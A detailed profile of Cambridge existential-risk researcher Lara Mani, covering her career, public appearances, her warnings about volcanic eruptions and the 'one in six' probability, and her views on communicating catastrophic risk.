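# Lara Mani's public outreach, media appearances and talks on catastrophic risk

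## Who Lara Mani is and where she has spoken

Lara Mani is a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats that could end civilisation or the human species. Her research covers the risk from volcanic eruptions and how people talk about very large disasters. Since 2020 she has spoken to journalists, podcast listeners, students and other scientists about the danger that eruptions pose to people who live far from any volcano, and about risk communication, which means informing people about a danger so that they can understand it and decide what to do.

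### Career

Mani studied geological hazards at the University of Portsmouth for her first degree. She then worked as a geotechnical engineer on redevelopment projects around the UK before taking a master's degree in volcanology in Clermont-Ferrand, France. In 2013 she began a doctorate at the University of Plymouth on how to explain volcanic hazards to the communities at risk from them, which she described in CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020) as the more social side of volcanology. For her doctorate she built a video game for people on St Vincent, an Eastern Caribbean island with an active volcano, La Soufrière.

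Mani came away from this work critical of how people in her field, disaster risk reduction, use creative outreach. She told CSER that they are fond of it but have very little evidence that it works. She wanted to provide some by evaluating outreach, which means measuring whether it changed what people know, feel or do. By the end of her doctorate, she was no longer sure where she fitted in academia. She returned to industry for a while, looked for openings, and joined CSER in January 2020.

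Existential risk was new to her, and she found the literature so overwhelming that she set up a reading group at the centre. When CSER asked her that November about the main challenges facing humanity, she put the climate crisis first and added that nobody could really tackle it without confronting inequality and poverty. She mentioned volcanoes last when describing her current research, as something she was "also continuing".

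La Soufrière erupted in 2020 and 2021, and Mani worked with the Seismic Research Centre of the University of the West Indies to evaluate how well the public had received warnings and advice during the crisis. According to CSER's *Lara Mani*, she was runner-up for one of the Cambridge Vice-Chancellor's awards for research impact and engagement in 2022 for this research. She also became co-lead of CSER's group on systemic risk, which studies how a failure in one part of a connected world, such as a port or a grain market, sets off failures in others. Her own work there traces how an eruption might do this.

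In 2025 she and the volcanologist Mike Cassidy registered a charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance. Cassidy's announcement, *Introducing* (2025), lists more than £92,000 raised in money and in kind, a pilot education programme for schools and communities in northern Indonesia, and a policy brief that the UN's disaster risk office featured in its 2025 global assessment. The founders were then seeking another £85,400, partly for a policy event in Geneva and partly to extend the Indonesian programme. In her more recent talks, Mani therefore speaks on volcanic risk both as a scholar and as the co-founder of a charity that raises funds to reduce it. This is a reason to check where her figures come from, though it has no bearing on whether they are right.

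Mani is probably now an Assistant Research Professor, the title given in the University of Cambridge's *Dr Lara Mani*, which was online by May 2026. However, the university's volcanology group still listed her as a Senior Research Associate in August 2026, and *Lara Mani*, from the university's Centre for Science and Policy, lists her as a Research Associate, her grade when she arrived in 2020. Staff pages often lag behind promotions, and the Centre's page clearly does, so the most senior title is the most likely to be current.

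### CSER and the project that hired her

A philosopher, a software entrepreneur and the astrophysicist Martin Rees founded CSER. According to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, they were convinced that threats to the whole human species need far more scientific investigation than they get. The centre brings together researchers from several disciplines. When Mani joined, CSER listed four research areas: biological risks, extreme risks to the global environment, risks from artificial intelligence, and the management of extreme technological risks. It also aimed to work with decision-makers to reduce the risks and to build a worldwide community of people studying them.

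Mani's job came out of a single grant. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a philanthropic funder, awarded $1,606,435 for a project called "A Science of Global Risk", to run from December 2019 to the end of November 2022 with Rees as director. The premise, in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, is that researchers and officials tend to take up one danger at a time, climate change or nuclear war for instance, although such dangers do not arise in isolation. The project therefore set out to study them as a class. It had three strands:

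- forecasting global risks and modelling the connections between them;
- writing practical policy proposals, together with the people who would have to use them;
- enlarging the circle of people in government, industry and civil society who work on such risks.

CSER framed the project as a test of the hypothesis that protecting humanity's long-term future requires a science of global risk that is rigorous, open to diverse groups, and able to produce proposals that fit the existing policy landscape.

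CSER recruited three people for the project in early 2020. One assisted Rees, another worked on public policy, and Mani was the postdoctoral researcher for communication and outreach, the role closest to the third strand. CSER asked her to build a body of evidence on which outreach techniques work for presenting global risk, and to find out how better knowledge of a risk turns into action.

Showing that a session changed people's behaviour is much harder than showing that they learned something. A questionnaire before and after the session can show learning, but to link later behaviour to the session, a researcher has to follow people for months and rule out other influences. Mani's plans in 2020 covered both. She wanted to know how well the public understands global risks and whether people expect those risks to affect their daily lives, which she regarded as the first step towards choosing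 a message. She was also studying whether *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI that CSER was already using with stakeholders, affected the decisions players went on to make. The game is a scenario exercise, a structured session in which participants play or reason through an imagined crisis.

### Global catastrophic risk, existential risk and eruption magnitude

In her public statements, Mani relies on two terms that journalists often treat as synonyms. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Existential risks are therefore a subset of global catastrophic risks. If an eruption dimmed the sun for two years and famine killed a hundred million people, but farming and government then revived, that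 would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Usage is looser than this, even in Cambridge. The university's page on CSER counts only threats to the species as existential, not the collapse of civilisation. CSER's notice for a lecture Mani gave in Australia, *UNSW Sydney Lecture*, includes unrecoverable collapse and lists volcanic eruptions alongside nuclear war and unaligned artificial intelligence. Her scholarly writing is more careful. *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, by Mani, Erwin and Johnson, places large eruptions and asteroid impacts in the broader category of global catastrophic risk, and argues that the risks from them have grown because human societies have become more complex. So when a presenter introduces Mani as an expert on existential risk and she then talks about volcanoes, it is usually safer to assume she is describing a catastrophe that humanity would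 survive.

She also refers to the size of eruptions, for which volcanologists use a scale called magnitude. It rests on the mass of material that a volcano throws out:

M = log₁₀(m) − 7

where m is the erupted mass in kilograms. The logarithm counts powers of ten, so each whole step up the scale means ten times more material. Subtracting 7 simply brings the results down to convenient small numbers.

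- **Magnitude 4.** A volcano that erupts 10¹¹ kilograms, or 100 million tonnes, scores 11 − 7 = 4. The explosive eruption of La Soufrière on St Vincent in April 2021 was of roughly this size.
- **Magnitude 6.** Here the mass is 10¹³ kilograms, or 10 billion tonnes, and 13 − 7 = 6. Pinatubo in the Philippines came close to this in 1991.
- **Magnitude 7.** The mass is 10¹⁴ kilograms, or 100 billion tonnes, and 14 − 7 = 7. The standard example is Tambora in Indonesia, in 1815.

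Tambora thus threw out about a thousand times as much mass as La Soufrière, though they are only three points apart. Doubling the mass adds about 0.3 points.

Press reports more often use the volcanic explosivity index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8 and depends mainly on the volume of ejected material. Most steps also mark a tenfold increase, so the two scales usually give similar numbers for the same eruption, and Mani has used both. Neither measures harm, which depends on what lies around and downwind of the volcano and on how much sulphur reaches the upper atmosphere. Mani made a related point to CSER about a paper she co-wrote in 2021, arguing that lower-magnitude eruptions are the likelier cause of global catastrophe, because they could disrupt critical systems.

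### Public appearances, 2020 to 2026

Only a recording or full transcript shows what Mani said at an appearance, and some of her appearances are known only from listings, which give the subject she or the organisers announced beforehand. The earliest substantial item is the CSER interview of November 2020, which is available in full as text.

Most of the press attention followed an article on large eruptions that Mani and Cassidy published in *Nature* in 2022. CSER lists coverage of the article in *The Times*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *L'Express* and several other outlets, some of which may have been written without talking to her. She discussed the article on the BBC World Service programme *Newsday*, according to an undated CSER notice that contains no quotes from her. A similar CSER notice covers a conversation that she and Cassidy had with *Geographical* magazine.

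Mani's television appearances are better preserved. On 27 August 2023, she and Cassidy both contributed to an edition of the German broadcaster DW's science programme *Tomorrow Today* about volcanoes. The recording and a complete transcript survive, but the transcript (DW, 2023) has no speaker labels, so anyone quoting either of them would need to check the video to see who is talking. A later DW item, *Hunga-Tonga volcano eruption sparks concern* (2024), runs for five and a half minutes. It may well reuse the 2023 footage rather than show a second interview, because the 2023 programme's passage on the same eruption is nearly as long.

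**Podcasts.** Mani was the guest on the third episode of *21st Talks*, a podcast now called *On What Matters*. Neither CSER nor On What Matters' *Communicating Existential Threats with Dr. Lara Mani* dates the episode, and both describe its subjects but provide no transcript. Her appearance on *Stories of Impact* on 15 June 2023, with Rees and the nuclear weapons specialist Paul Ingram, is much better documented. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Existential Risk with Lord Martin Rees* (2023) has the audio, a link to a transcript, and several direct quotations from her. The foundation owns the podcast and had paid for her project, so this was a friendly setting where hard questioning was unlikely.

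Her most recent podcast appearance is on *Disorder*, in a 55-minute episode from 26 August 2025 called *Are we prepared for global disasters?* Jane Kinninmont, one of the presenters, interviewed her at a symposium on systemic risk earlier that summer. The audio is online. The show notes on RUSI's page, *Are We Prepared for Global Disasters?*, link to Mani's charity but don't attribute any statements to her.

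**Conferences.** CSER runs its own international meeting, the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. It planned one for April 2020, three months after Mani arrived, but postponed it as the pandemic spread and later scheduled it for 19 April 2022 at Jesus College. Mani's busiest documented month of conferences is June 2025, known mainly from her posts on the social network Bluesky (Mani, 2025), which record where she was and what she planned to talk about but very little of what she said. She attended the systemic risk symposium at Les Fontaines, in France, where she became co-lead of a new international working group on systemic and catastrophic risk. A week later, at a Society for Risk Analysis conference in Stavanger, Norway, she helped to launch Joining Forces, a network for people who communicate risk in different sectors. At the end of the month she was due to give a fifteen-minute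 talk in Geneva, at the congress of the international volcanologists' association, on how to respond to globally disruptive eruptions.

Mani's talks to student, university and public audiences are known almost entirely from listings. Her Sydney lecture, for two research groups at the University of New South Wales, was closed to the public, and its notice is undated. Talks.cam's *Building global resilience to volcanic eruptions* (2024) lists a Cambridge volcanology seminar on 13 May 2024 but has no abstract. By that November, CSER had advertised a lecture to CUSPE, a Cambridge society for science and policy, titled *Building societal preparedness for globally disruptive volcanic eruptions*. Her evening talk at Cambridge's Centre for Mathematical Sciences on 3 February 2025 has an abstract. According to Talks.cam's *Building global resilience to high-impact volcanic eruptions* (2025), she intended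 to combine her two subjects by asking which messages and tools make policymakers, industry and the public more aware of extreme eruptions.

In March 2025, Mani spoke to a general audience at the Heong Gallery in Downing College, Cambridge, during *MAGMA RISING*, an exhibition of art and science about Icelandic volcanoes. She returned for a weekend at the end of the month to run lava-modelling workshops for the Cambridge Festival.

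Searches turned up no talks or interviews by Mani from 2026. This is weak evidence that she gave none, because a closed lecture like the one in Sydney can easily leave no public record.

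## Her warnings about volcanic eruptions

Mani's first widely reported warning was about moderate eruptions. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argued that an eruption's size has become a poor guide to its risk of causing a global catastrophe, because so much of what the world economy relies on now sits near volcanoes that produce only moderate eruptions. They had found an assumption in their own field that larger eruptions were more likely to cause such a catastrophe. The 1815 eruption of Tambora fits this assumption well. It put enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and crops failed across Europe.

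### Pinch points

Many shipping lanes, submarine cables and air routes converge on a few narrow places for efficiency. Some of these places are close to volcanoes capable of eruptions between 3 and 6 on the volcanic explosivity index, which happen far more often than eruptions of 7 or 8. Mani and her co-authors argue that such an eruption might do only regional damage itself, but if it cut a network that has no easy substitute, the failure could spread to industries and markets on other continents. They call a place where this could happen a pinch point and list seven: Taiwan, the border between China and North Korea, the Luzon Strait, the Strait of Malacca, the Mediterranean, the North Atlantic and the Pacific Northwest of the United States.

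Ships use the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, to pass between the South China Sea and the Philippine Sea. At least 17 submarine cables also run through it, linking China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. A chain of volcanoes, including Pinatubo, Taal and Babuyan Claro, runs alongside the strait. An explosive eruption could close the shipping lane with ash and set off an underwater landslide that snaps the cables. In 2006, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake there triggered landslides that severed nine cables. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communication capacity, financial markets suffered, and eleven ships took 49 days to repair the damage.

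This is good evidence that the first links in the chain are real, but weaker evidence for the last one, since the region recovered within weeks and the episode was not a global catastrophe.

The paper's main historical comparison has the same limitation. When Eyjafjallajökull erupted in Iceland in 2010, the ash closed European airspace and cost the global economy about $5 billion. Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 was about 100 times larger, yet Mani and colleagues put its economic impact at $374 million, or $740 million in 2021 prices. On those figures, the smaller eruption cost about 7 to 13 times as much, depending on whether Pinatubo's losses are adjusted for inflation. The two estimates probably aren't fully comparable, because the usual one for Pinatubo covers damage within the Philippines, while the Icelandic one covers knock-on losses worldwide. Pinatubo also killed several hundred people.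 Still, the gap is wide enough to support the claim that location can matter more than size. But $5 billion was less than 0.01% of world output in 2010.

The paper relies on models to estimate much larger losses. In one scenario, a magnitude 6 eruption at Merapi in Java closes the airspace of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, with up to $2.51 trillion of lost output over five years. In another, at Mount Rainier near Seattle, the loss reaches $7.63 trillion. Both eruptions are at the very top of the range that the paper calls lower-magnitude, so the scenarios are little guide to what a magnitude 3 or 4 eruption could do.

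In her comment for the press, Mani said people should stop thinking in terms of colossal eruptions that destroy the world. In Mani, Tzachor and Cole's (2021) announcement on CSER's website, she called this older picture "valid" but said smaller eruptions were the more probable route to catastrophe. The version of the comment in European Scientist's *Small volcanoes can be just as dangerous as big volcanoes* has a reference to Hollywood films instead of this concession. According to the same article, eruptions in Indonesia could disrupt up to 40% of global trade. The paper gives 40% as the share of trade that passes through the Strait of Malacca each year, and ships can take other routes.

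### The 2022 article in *Nature*

On 15 January 2022, the undersea volcano Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai exploded in the South Pacific. That August, in the commentary *Huge volcanic eruptions*, Cassidy and Mani (2022) used the eruption to argue that the world is unprepared for one 10 to 100 times larger. This focus on colossal eruptions was a considerable change from Mani's paper of a year earlier, but the two are compatible, since a volcano can harm distant people both by cutting networks and by cooling the climate.

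Cassidy and Mani proposed work of four kinds.

- **Finding the volcanoes.** Ice cores preserve traces of 97 very large eruptions over the last 60,000 years, and volcanologists know where only a handful of them took place.
- **Monitoring.** According to the University of Cambridge, only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer anywhere near them, and only a third of the resulting data reached the global database of volcanic unrest. Mani added that volcanologists had wanted a dedicated satellite for over twenty years and sometimes relied on the generosity of private companies for images.
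- **Preparedness.** This includes teaching communities what to expect, and "nowcasting", which means sending people advice during an eruption, for instance to clear ash from a roof before it collapses.
- **Volcano geoengineering.** Cassidy and Mani wanted research on counteracting the cooling after an eruption, and on manipulating the magma beneath a volcano before one.

Mani's press statements were blunter than the proposals. She put the odds of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years at one in six, "a roll of the dice", and called the current underinvestment "simply reckless". Many outlets, including Maghribi in *Volcanoes are the next big threat humanity is unprepared for*, ran these lines almost as the university had issued them. In the headlines on CSER's list of coverage, *The Times* led with the one-in-six chance and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK with the dice. *National Geographic*'s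 Spanish edition wrote of super-eruptions, which are ten times larger than the eruptions in Mani's statement and far less likely.

In Eos' *People Need to Think Bigger About Volcanic Catastrophes* (2022), Mani explained that she had been reading about worst-case eruptions and found that philosophers, not volcanologists, had written the work. "It felt like we were being misrepresented," she said. Einat Lev, a volcano researcher at Columbia University who had no part in the article, agreed that a dedicated satellite would be a game changer. Mani told Geographical that the hours after the Tongan eruption were "very sobering", with volcanologists emailing one another to ask whether it was serious and whether it would affect the climate. They had no coordinated international network to turn to. Her first priorities were to set one up and to improve monitoring and early warning in Indonesia, the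 Philippines and the rest of Southeast Asia. She also discussed the article on the BBC's *Newsday*. The two longest interviews, in Gizmodo and Nautilus' *Are We Ready for the Next Massive Volcano?*, were with Cassidy alone, and he, rather than Mani, explained publicly how they had arrived at one in six.

### Where "one in six" comes from

The figure is based on a study by Lin and colleagues, first released in 2021, of ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica. A large eruption leaves a spike of sulphur in the ice, which researchers can date and measure. Cassidy told Leffer in *Humanity Is 'Woefully Unprepared' for a Major Volcanic Eruption* that the ice shows about 97 eruptions of Tambora's size or more in 60,000 years, about one every 625 years. He converted this to a one-in-seven chance per century. He then added a one-in-150 chance for magnitude 8, which rests on only three or four eruptions,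 to get one in six.

The sum is slightly generous. If eruptions strike at random at an average interval of T years, the chance of at least one in a century is

P = 1 − e^(−100/T)

With T = 625, this gives 14.8%, close to one in seven. Adding the one-in-150 chance of a magnitude 8 eruption raises it to about 15.5%, or roughly one in six and a half. But Cassidy described the 625-year interval as covering magnitude 7 "or anything above", which would already include magnitude 8 eruptions. One in six per century means an annual chance of about 0.18%, or one eruption in roughly 550 years, while the ice cores imply 0.16%, or one in 625.

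The choice of record affects the estimated interval much more than rounding does. In 2018, Rougier and colleagues estimated the interval from the deposits that eruptions leave in rock, and their estimate was about twice as long.

| Evidence for magnitude 7 eruptions | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cores | 625 years | 15% |
| Rock record, central estimate | 1,200 years | 8% |
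| Rock record, short end of the 95% range | 680 years | 14% |
| Rock record, long end of the 95% range | 2,100 years | 5% |

Cassidy and Mani prefer the ice cores, and they have some reason to, since the rock record probably misses eruptions whose deposits have eroded. But magnitude is a measure of erupted mass, while ice cores record sulphur, so a sulphur-rich eruption of magnitude 6 could leave a bigger spike than a sulphur-poor one of magnitude 7. The one-in-six figure is therefore strictly the chance of an eruption that releases at least as much sulphur as Tambora did, which Mani shortens to a "magnitude seven explosion". Sulphur is a better guide than magnitude to an eruption's effect on the climate. The rate of large eruptions may also have changed, since the same ice cores show more of them between 16,000 and 9,000 years ago, when the ice sheets were melting.

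The chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century is probably between 5% and 17%, and more likely in the upper half of that range. Volcanologists count three eruptions of about that size in the last 1,100 years (Paektu in 946, Rinjani in 1257 and Tambora). That sample is too small to settle the rate, but it gives no reason to think Mani's figure of one in six is far too high. Even on her figure, the odds are five to one against, so an eruption is not "due", the word Nautilus used. Cassidy himself made this point to Leffer.

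The one-in-six figure is also not the chance that civilisation collapses. Mani told the press that eruptions of this size "have caused abrupt climate change and collapse of civilisations in the distant past." She and Cassidy were more careful in a joint essay the year before, written for readers interested in existential risk. They wrote that eruptions may have contributed, directly or indirectly, to the fall of some smaller civilisations, such as the Minoans, but that scholars disagree about this. Tambora brought famine and unrest, and by Cassidy's account about 100,000 people died locally, but states and farming survived. In the essay, they also thought it highly unlikely that an explosive eruption would wipe out humanity directly, and left open whether one could bring down civilisation. They declined to replace the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk from supervolcanoes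 this century is about 1 in 10,000, which is some 1,700 times smaller than one in six. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* similarly treats magnitude 7 as a likely global catastrophe and reserves possible collapse or extinction for magnitude 8 and above.

### Comparisons with asteroids

Mani often compares the danger of volcanic eruptions to that of asteroids. She told the University of Cambridge that a giant eruption would affect the climate about as much as the impact of an asteroid one kilometre wide, and is hundreds of times more likely. Frequency estimates support the claim about likelihood. Astronomers usually estimate one such impact about every 500,000 years, compared with one eruption every 625 years, a ratio of 800. They have also found most of the near-Earth asteroids of that size and know of none on course to hit this century, which makes the ratio even larger. The claim of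 similar effects is less certain, because the effects depend heavily on where the asteroid lands and how much sulphur the volcano releases.

She also called the Tongan eruption "the volcanic equivalent of an asteroid just missing the Earth". The comparison fits the threat to infrastructure better than the threat to climate. The explosion killed four people and cut Tonga off, and it would have done far more harm beside the Strait of Malacca or in the Mediterranean. But an asteroid that just misses is large enough to cause a catastrophe if it hits, whereas Cassidy thought the Tongan eruption was only magnitude 5 or 6. It was also partly under water, which removed much of the sulphur. The university described it as the largest eruption ever recorded by instruments, but Pinatubo erupted more material, and Eos more precisely called Tonga the biggest *atmospheric explosion*.

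Mani contrasted the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on asteroid threats every year with a severe lack of "global financing and coordination" for volcanoes. Eos illustrated this with a $300 million NASA mission to test whether a spacecraft could push an asteroid off course, although that is the cost of one mission, not an annual budget. Mani's wording is more defensible than Cassidy's remark that volcanoes get "next to nothing", because the United States, Italy, Japan and others do fund national observatories, though no one funds monitoring of the whole planet. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an estimate that a global monitoring system would cost $370 million a year and return at least ten times that. Cassidy understated the annual loss from eruptions when he told Gizmodo that multi-trillion-dollar losses spread over 600 years come to about $1 billion a year. A loss of $7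 trillion, his figure for a magnitude 6 eruption, would come to nearly $12 billion a year.

Mani's weakest comparison is with asteroid deflection. She said that affecting a volcano directly may seem inconceivable, but so did deflecting asteroids until NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. Engineers had, however, been studying deflection since the 1960s. More importantly, the two problems differ. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead and test deflection on one that threatens nobody, as NASA did in September 2022, but magma lies out of sight under places where people live, and volcanologists still can't reliably forecast how large an eruption will be.

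### Cooling, and whether to intervene

Cassidy told Nautilus that a very large eruption could cool the world by anything from 1 to 5°C. Hi-News.ru's *Что произойдет с человечеством, если случится извержение супервулкана* (2024), a short popular account, describes research on past super-eruptions which found that they would not make the climate extremely cold. This is physically plausible because sulphur gas turns into droplets that reflect sunlight, and when there is a great deal of gas the droplets may grow larger. Larger droplets reflect less light for their weight and fall out of the air sooner, so the cooling may not increase in proportion to the sulphur.

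Toba, in Sumatra, is the usual test case. Its eruption about 74,000 years ago was the largest of the last 100,000 years, and some scientists have proposed that the resulting volcanic winter reduced humanity to a few thousand people. Others dispute this, partly because archaeologists have found sites in India and South Africa where people seem to have lived through it.

Cassidy and Mani answered both doubts in their joint essay. They agreed that cooling does not rise in step with magnitude. Toba ejected over 100 times as much material as Rinjani did in 1257, but perhaps a broadly similar amount of sulphur. They saw this as a reason to worry more about magnitude 7 eruptions, which are more common than magnitude 8 eruptions and may affect the climate nearly as much. They also cited research suggesting that a warmer atmosphere and ocean could increase the cooling from a tropical eruption by up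 to 60%. They thought humanity's survival of Toba was little evidence of how a society that depends on ports, grain markets and power grids would fare, and no magnitude 8 eruption has occurred since civilisation began.

The reply on magnitude is convincing within limits, and their argument depends less on the worst case than one might expect. Cassidy puts Tambora's average cooling at only one degree, which was enough to cause famine. They took a modern estimate from a model of nuclear war between India and Pakistan, in which 1.8°C of cooling cut world crop production by about 11%. The parallel is imperfect because that model assumes five years of cooling, and volcanic sulphur often clears sooner. Harm would also be uneven. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites nuclear winter modelling in which island nations in the Southern Hemisphere might fare better than the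 northern continents.

The proposal to intervene has attracted more suspicion. Cassidy described to Leffer two ways to limit the cooling after an eruption, either removing the sulphur from the atmosphere faster or adding short-lived warming gases to offset it for a few years. Geographical reported the reverse, that he imagined an aircraft releasing sulphur aerosols to prevent a volcanic winter, which would make the cooling worse. Cassidy's other idea was to drill towards magma and fracture the surrounding rock so that gas escapes gradually. Geothermal drilling crews have accidentally hit magma several times, in Iceland, Kenya and Hawaii, without causing a serious eruption. Cassidy conceded that those pockets were tiny compared with the ones that feed a magnitude 7 eruption.

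Intervening in a volcano could set off the eruption it was meant to prevent, or delay it and make it more violent. When readers of the joint essay raised this, the reply was that intervention is probably too risky until scientists can model how magma would respond, and that laboratory and computer studies should come first. Cassidy and Mani later wrote a paper with the futures researcher Anders Sandberg on the ethics of volcano geoengineering. According to the discussion of *Introducing*, Cassidy's announcement of their charity, the paper's suggestion was research into removing volcanic aerosols from the stratosphere. This seems the right priority because removal would begin after an eruption and so could not trigger one, though it could still disturb rainfall or the ozone layer. Another contributor to the discussion preferred piling soil on top of a supervolcano, the favourite from a review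 of 64 possible interventions. Nobody has shown that any of these would work at the necessary scale. Cassidy and Mani accepted that preparing to grow food without much sunlight is less risky and would also help after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact.

### The Global Volcano Risk Alliance

The Global Volcano Risk Alliance is Cassidy and Mani's attempt to supply the coordination they found missing in 2022. The charity cites the Tongan eruption as a key motive, noting that the nearest monitoring station able to support early warnings was over 700 kilometres away. According to the Charity Commission, it was registered on 18 February 2025, and its activities are workshops and scenario exercises for policymakers, promoting safer policies, education, grants and research. The Commission lists seven trustees, including Cassidy as chair.

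The charity's plans for 2026 were small compared with the problem. Besides the Geneva event and the Indonesian school programme, *Introducing* budgets £15,000 to assess monitoring and public warnings in Bolivia, £23,300 for a part-time salary and running costs, and just over £1,000 for scenario exercises with governments and aid agencies. The charity also wants to work with insurers, shipping companies and airlines, which follows directly from the pinch-point paper. Very little of this involves the magma engineering that drew attention in 2022.

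In its fundraising, the one-in-six figure has changed meaning. *Introducing* refers to a "1 in 6 chance of a catastrophic shock this century" and says a warmer climate would add 60% to the severity. The first figure was originally the chance of an eruption, which might not be catastrophic, and the second was an upper limit.

Much of the charity's publicity has come through Cassidy, who announced its launch at the end of an *Aeon* essay about volcanoes that seem extinct. He wrote that about 75% of eruptions rated 5 on the explosivity index followed at least a century of dormancy. As for Mani, the charity's own publicity refers back to the interview that she and Cassidy gave DW about Tonga.

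The figure was still circulating in September 2026, when the Israeli news site Walla published *התפרצות געשית אדירה עלולה להרעיב מיליארדים* ("A huge volcanic eruption could starve billions"). The article's summary attributes the warning to unnamed researchers and puts the chance in the coming century at one in six. The number and the complaint about preparedness both match the 2022 article, which is very probably their original source. Walla's immediate source is harder to identify. Jehn's opinion piece *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, published on 2 September 2026, fits the timing and theme, since it opens with an eruption in Southeast Asia followed by worldwide hunger. But its opening mentions neither Mani nor the one-in-six figure, and nothing firmly connects the two articles. It is also unclear whether Walla quotes Mani, so its report can't be counted as a new statement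 by her.

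## Her interviews on how to talk about catastrophe

Mani has to interest people in disasters that will probably happen far away, if they happen in their lifetimes at all. She discussed this problem in three interviews between 2020 and 2023. In the two that have a surviving written record, her main example was climate change, not volcanoes.

### The three interviews

Coleman Snell interviewed her for *21st Talks*. On What Matters' listing in a podcast directory gives the episode's date as 12 October 2020 and its length as 83 minutes. According to On What Matters' description, they discussed how hard it is to communicate existential and global catastrophic risks to the public, politicians and business people, and how to help the public understand and act on climate change, AI and volcanic eruptions. The description attributes no opinions to Mani.

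In her written interview with CSER of 3 November 2020, Mani said she wanted the conversation about climate change to move on from whether it is real to what to do about it. She said the difficulty was making people see what their behaviour leads to, especially when the harm falls "on the other side of the world" or goes unseen in the sea and the air. She was working on the subject because she wanted to live in a world "where we can feel safe and equal", and to leave it better than she found it.

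For the third interview, the journalist Richard Sergay spoke to Mani, Martin Rees and Paul Ingram together. Stories of Impact (2023) released the 52-minute episode on 6 June, nine days before the Templeton World Charity Foundation posted its write-up. The foundation had funded the project that hired Mani. Its staff chose which of her remarks to highlight, and four of the write-up's eight takeaways quote or paraphrase her.

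Mani returned to distance in these remarks. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's paraphrase, she said many people see climate change as a remote problem that doesn't affect them directly, which makes it hard to win widespread concern and action. In 2020 she had instead described people who cause harm without seeing it. The two groups need different messages, since a film about a flooded village abroad might reach people who don't see the harm they cause, while a flood map of their own street might reach those who don't expect to be harmed.

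She also said that getting people to take risks seriously and moving them from extrinsic to intrinsic motivation is "a very complex issue". Extrinsic motivation comes from a separate reward or penalty, such as a cheaper insurance premium or a fine, while intrinsic motivation comes from valuing the activity itself. The usual argument for relying on intrinsic motivation is that people who act for payment or under pressure tend to stop once it ends. This argument is fairly strong for global catastrophes, because the reward for preparing may not arrive for centuries.

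Mani thought the first step was to build awareness, especially in government and policy. Rees agreed, and added that the cause needs charismatic figures. There is some tension between Mani's two points, because governments mostly change behaviour through laws, taxes and subsidies, which give everyone else extrinsic motives. The two points are consistent if she meant the policymakers' own motives, but this is unclear from the quoted remarks.

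Mani said little about AI. She told CSER that she was studying whether the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* could engage stakeholders in conversations about AI safety and ethics. She also recommended *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media, as a gentle introduction to existential risk. All the remarks about AI in the *Stories of Impact* write-up come from her colleagues Ingram and Rees. Ingram said that advances expected to take ten years seemed to have taken less than two, and he worried about deepfakes. Rees warned that nobody fully understands what happens inside AI systems, and wanted people to be able to contest a machine's legal, medical or financial decisions.

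### Inequality, duty and hope

Mani claims that inequality and poverty underpin catastrophic risks, so societies can't prevent or reduce those risks without first confronting inequality and poverty. She didn't explain the mechanism to CSER, but disaster researchers commonly point out that the same storm or ashfall does more damage to people with weak houses, no savings and little political influence. Poverty also limits who can help to reduce a risk. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, published in October 2026, lists unmet basic needs and a lack of time or money among the obstacles to joining climate campaigns.

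The word "first" is harder to defend, because under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without waiting for an end to poverty. But they had to set up a fund to help poorer countries comply, which suggests that a policy on global risk needs to account for inequality from the start but doesn't have to solve it first.

Mani told Sergay that there is "a moral imperative" to make sure that people "even just think about existential risks". Rees went further and called it an ethical imperative to ensure that humans flourish in future centuries. Mani's claim is more modest, because even someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to find out what might kill them.

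*Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* (2025) provides some evidence that moral arguments can move people. Participants who received moral arguments for climate action recorded civic and political actions at a rate 34% higher than the control group. These actions included looking up information, talking to friends and joining a campaign group. The difference was smaller when measured in days, with the treated participants recording an action on about 18 of the 56 days and the control group on 16.

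Ingram hoped that people would wake up in time and become more compassionate. Mani's hope had more to do with governance. She was "pretty hopeful that we're on a positive track", because COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine had brought these risks into discussion and the public was coming to understand them better. She cites no survey for this in the quoted remarks. It is plausible, since people saw how shocks spread when the virus closed schools and the war raised food prices in countries far from the fighting. But people who have lived through a pandemic haven't necessarily learned anything about volcanoes. In August 2022, more than two years into the pandemic and six months into the war, Mani was still calling the underinvestment in volcanic risk reckless.

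### Does awareness lead to action?

Climate change is a good test of whether awareness leads people to act, because so many people are already aware of it. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, cite surveys in which 73% of Americans and 86% of people worldwide believe that climate change is happening, and note that many of them don't act on the belief. Even people who are alarmed often don't act. *Role model narratives are underutilized in Instagram and TikTok climate action posts* (2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans see climate change as an urgent threat, but only 34% of this alarmed group take part in climate activism, while another 46% say they would be willing to.

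Teaching has also performed poorly in experiments. In *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) reviewed meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on behaviour in areas from epidemics to community violence. Among interventions aimed at individuals, those that targeted knowledge ranked last by impact, below those that targeted skills, attitudes, beliefs or emotions.

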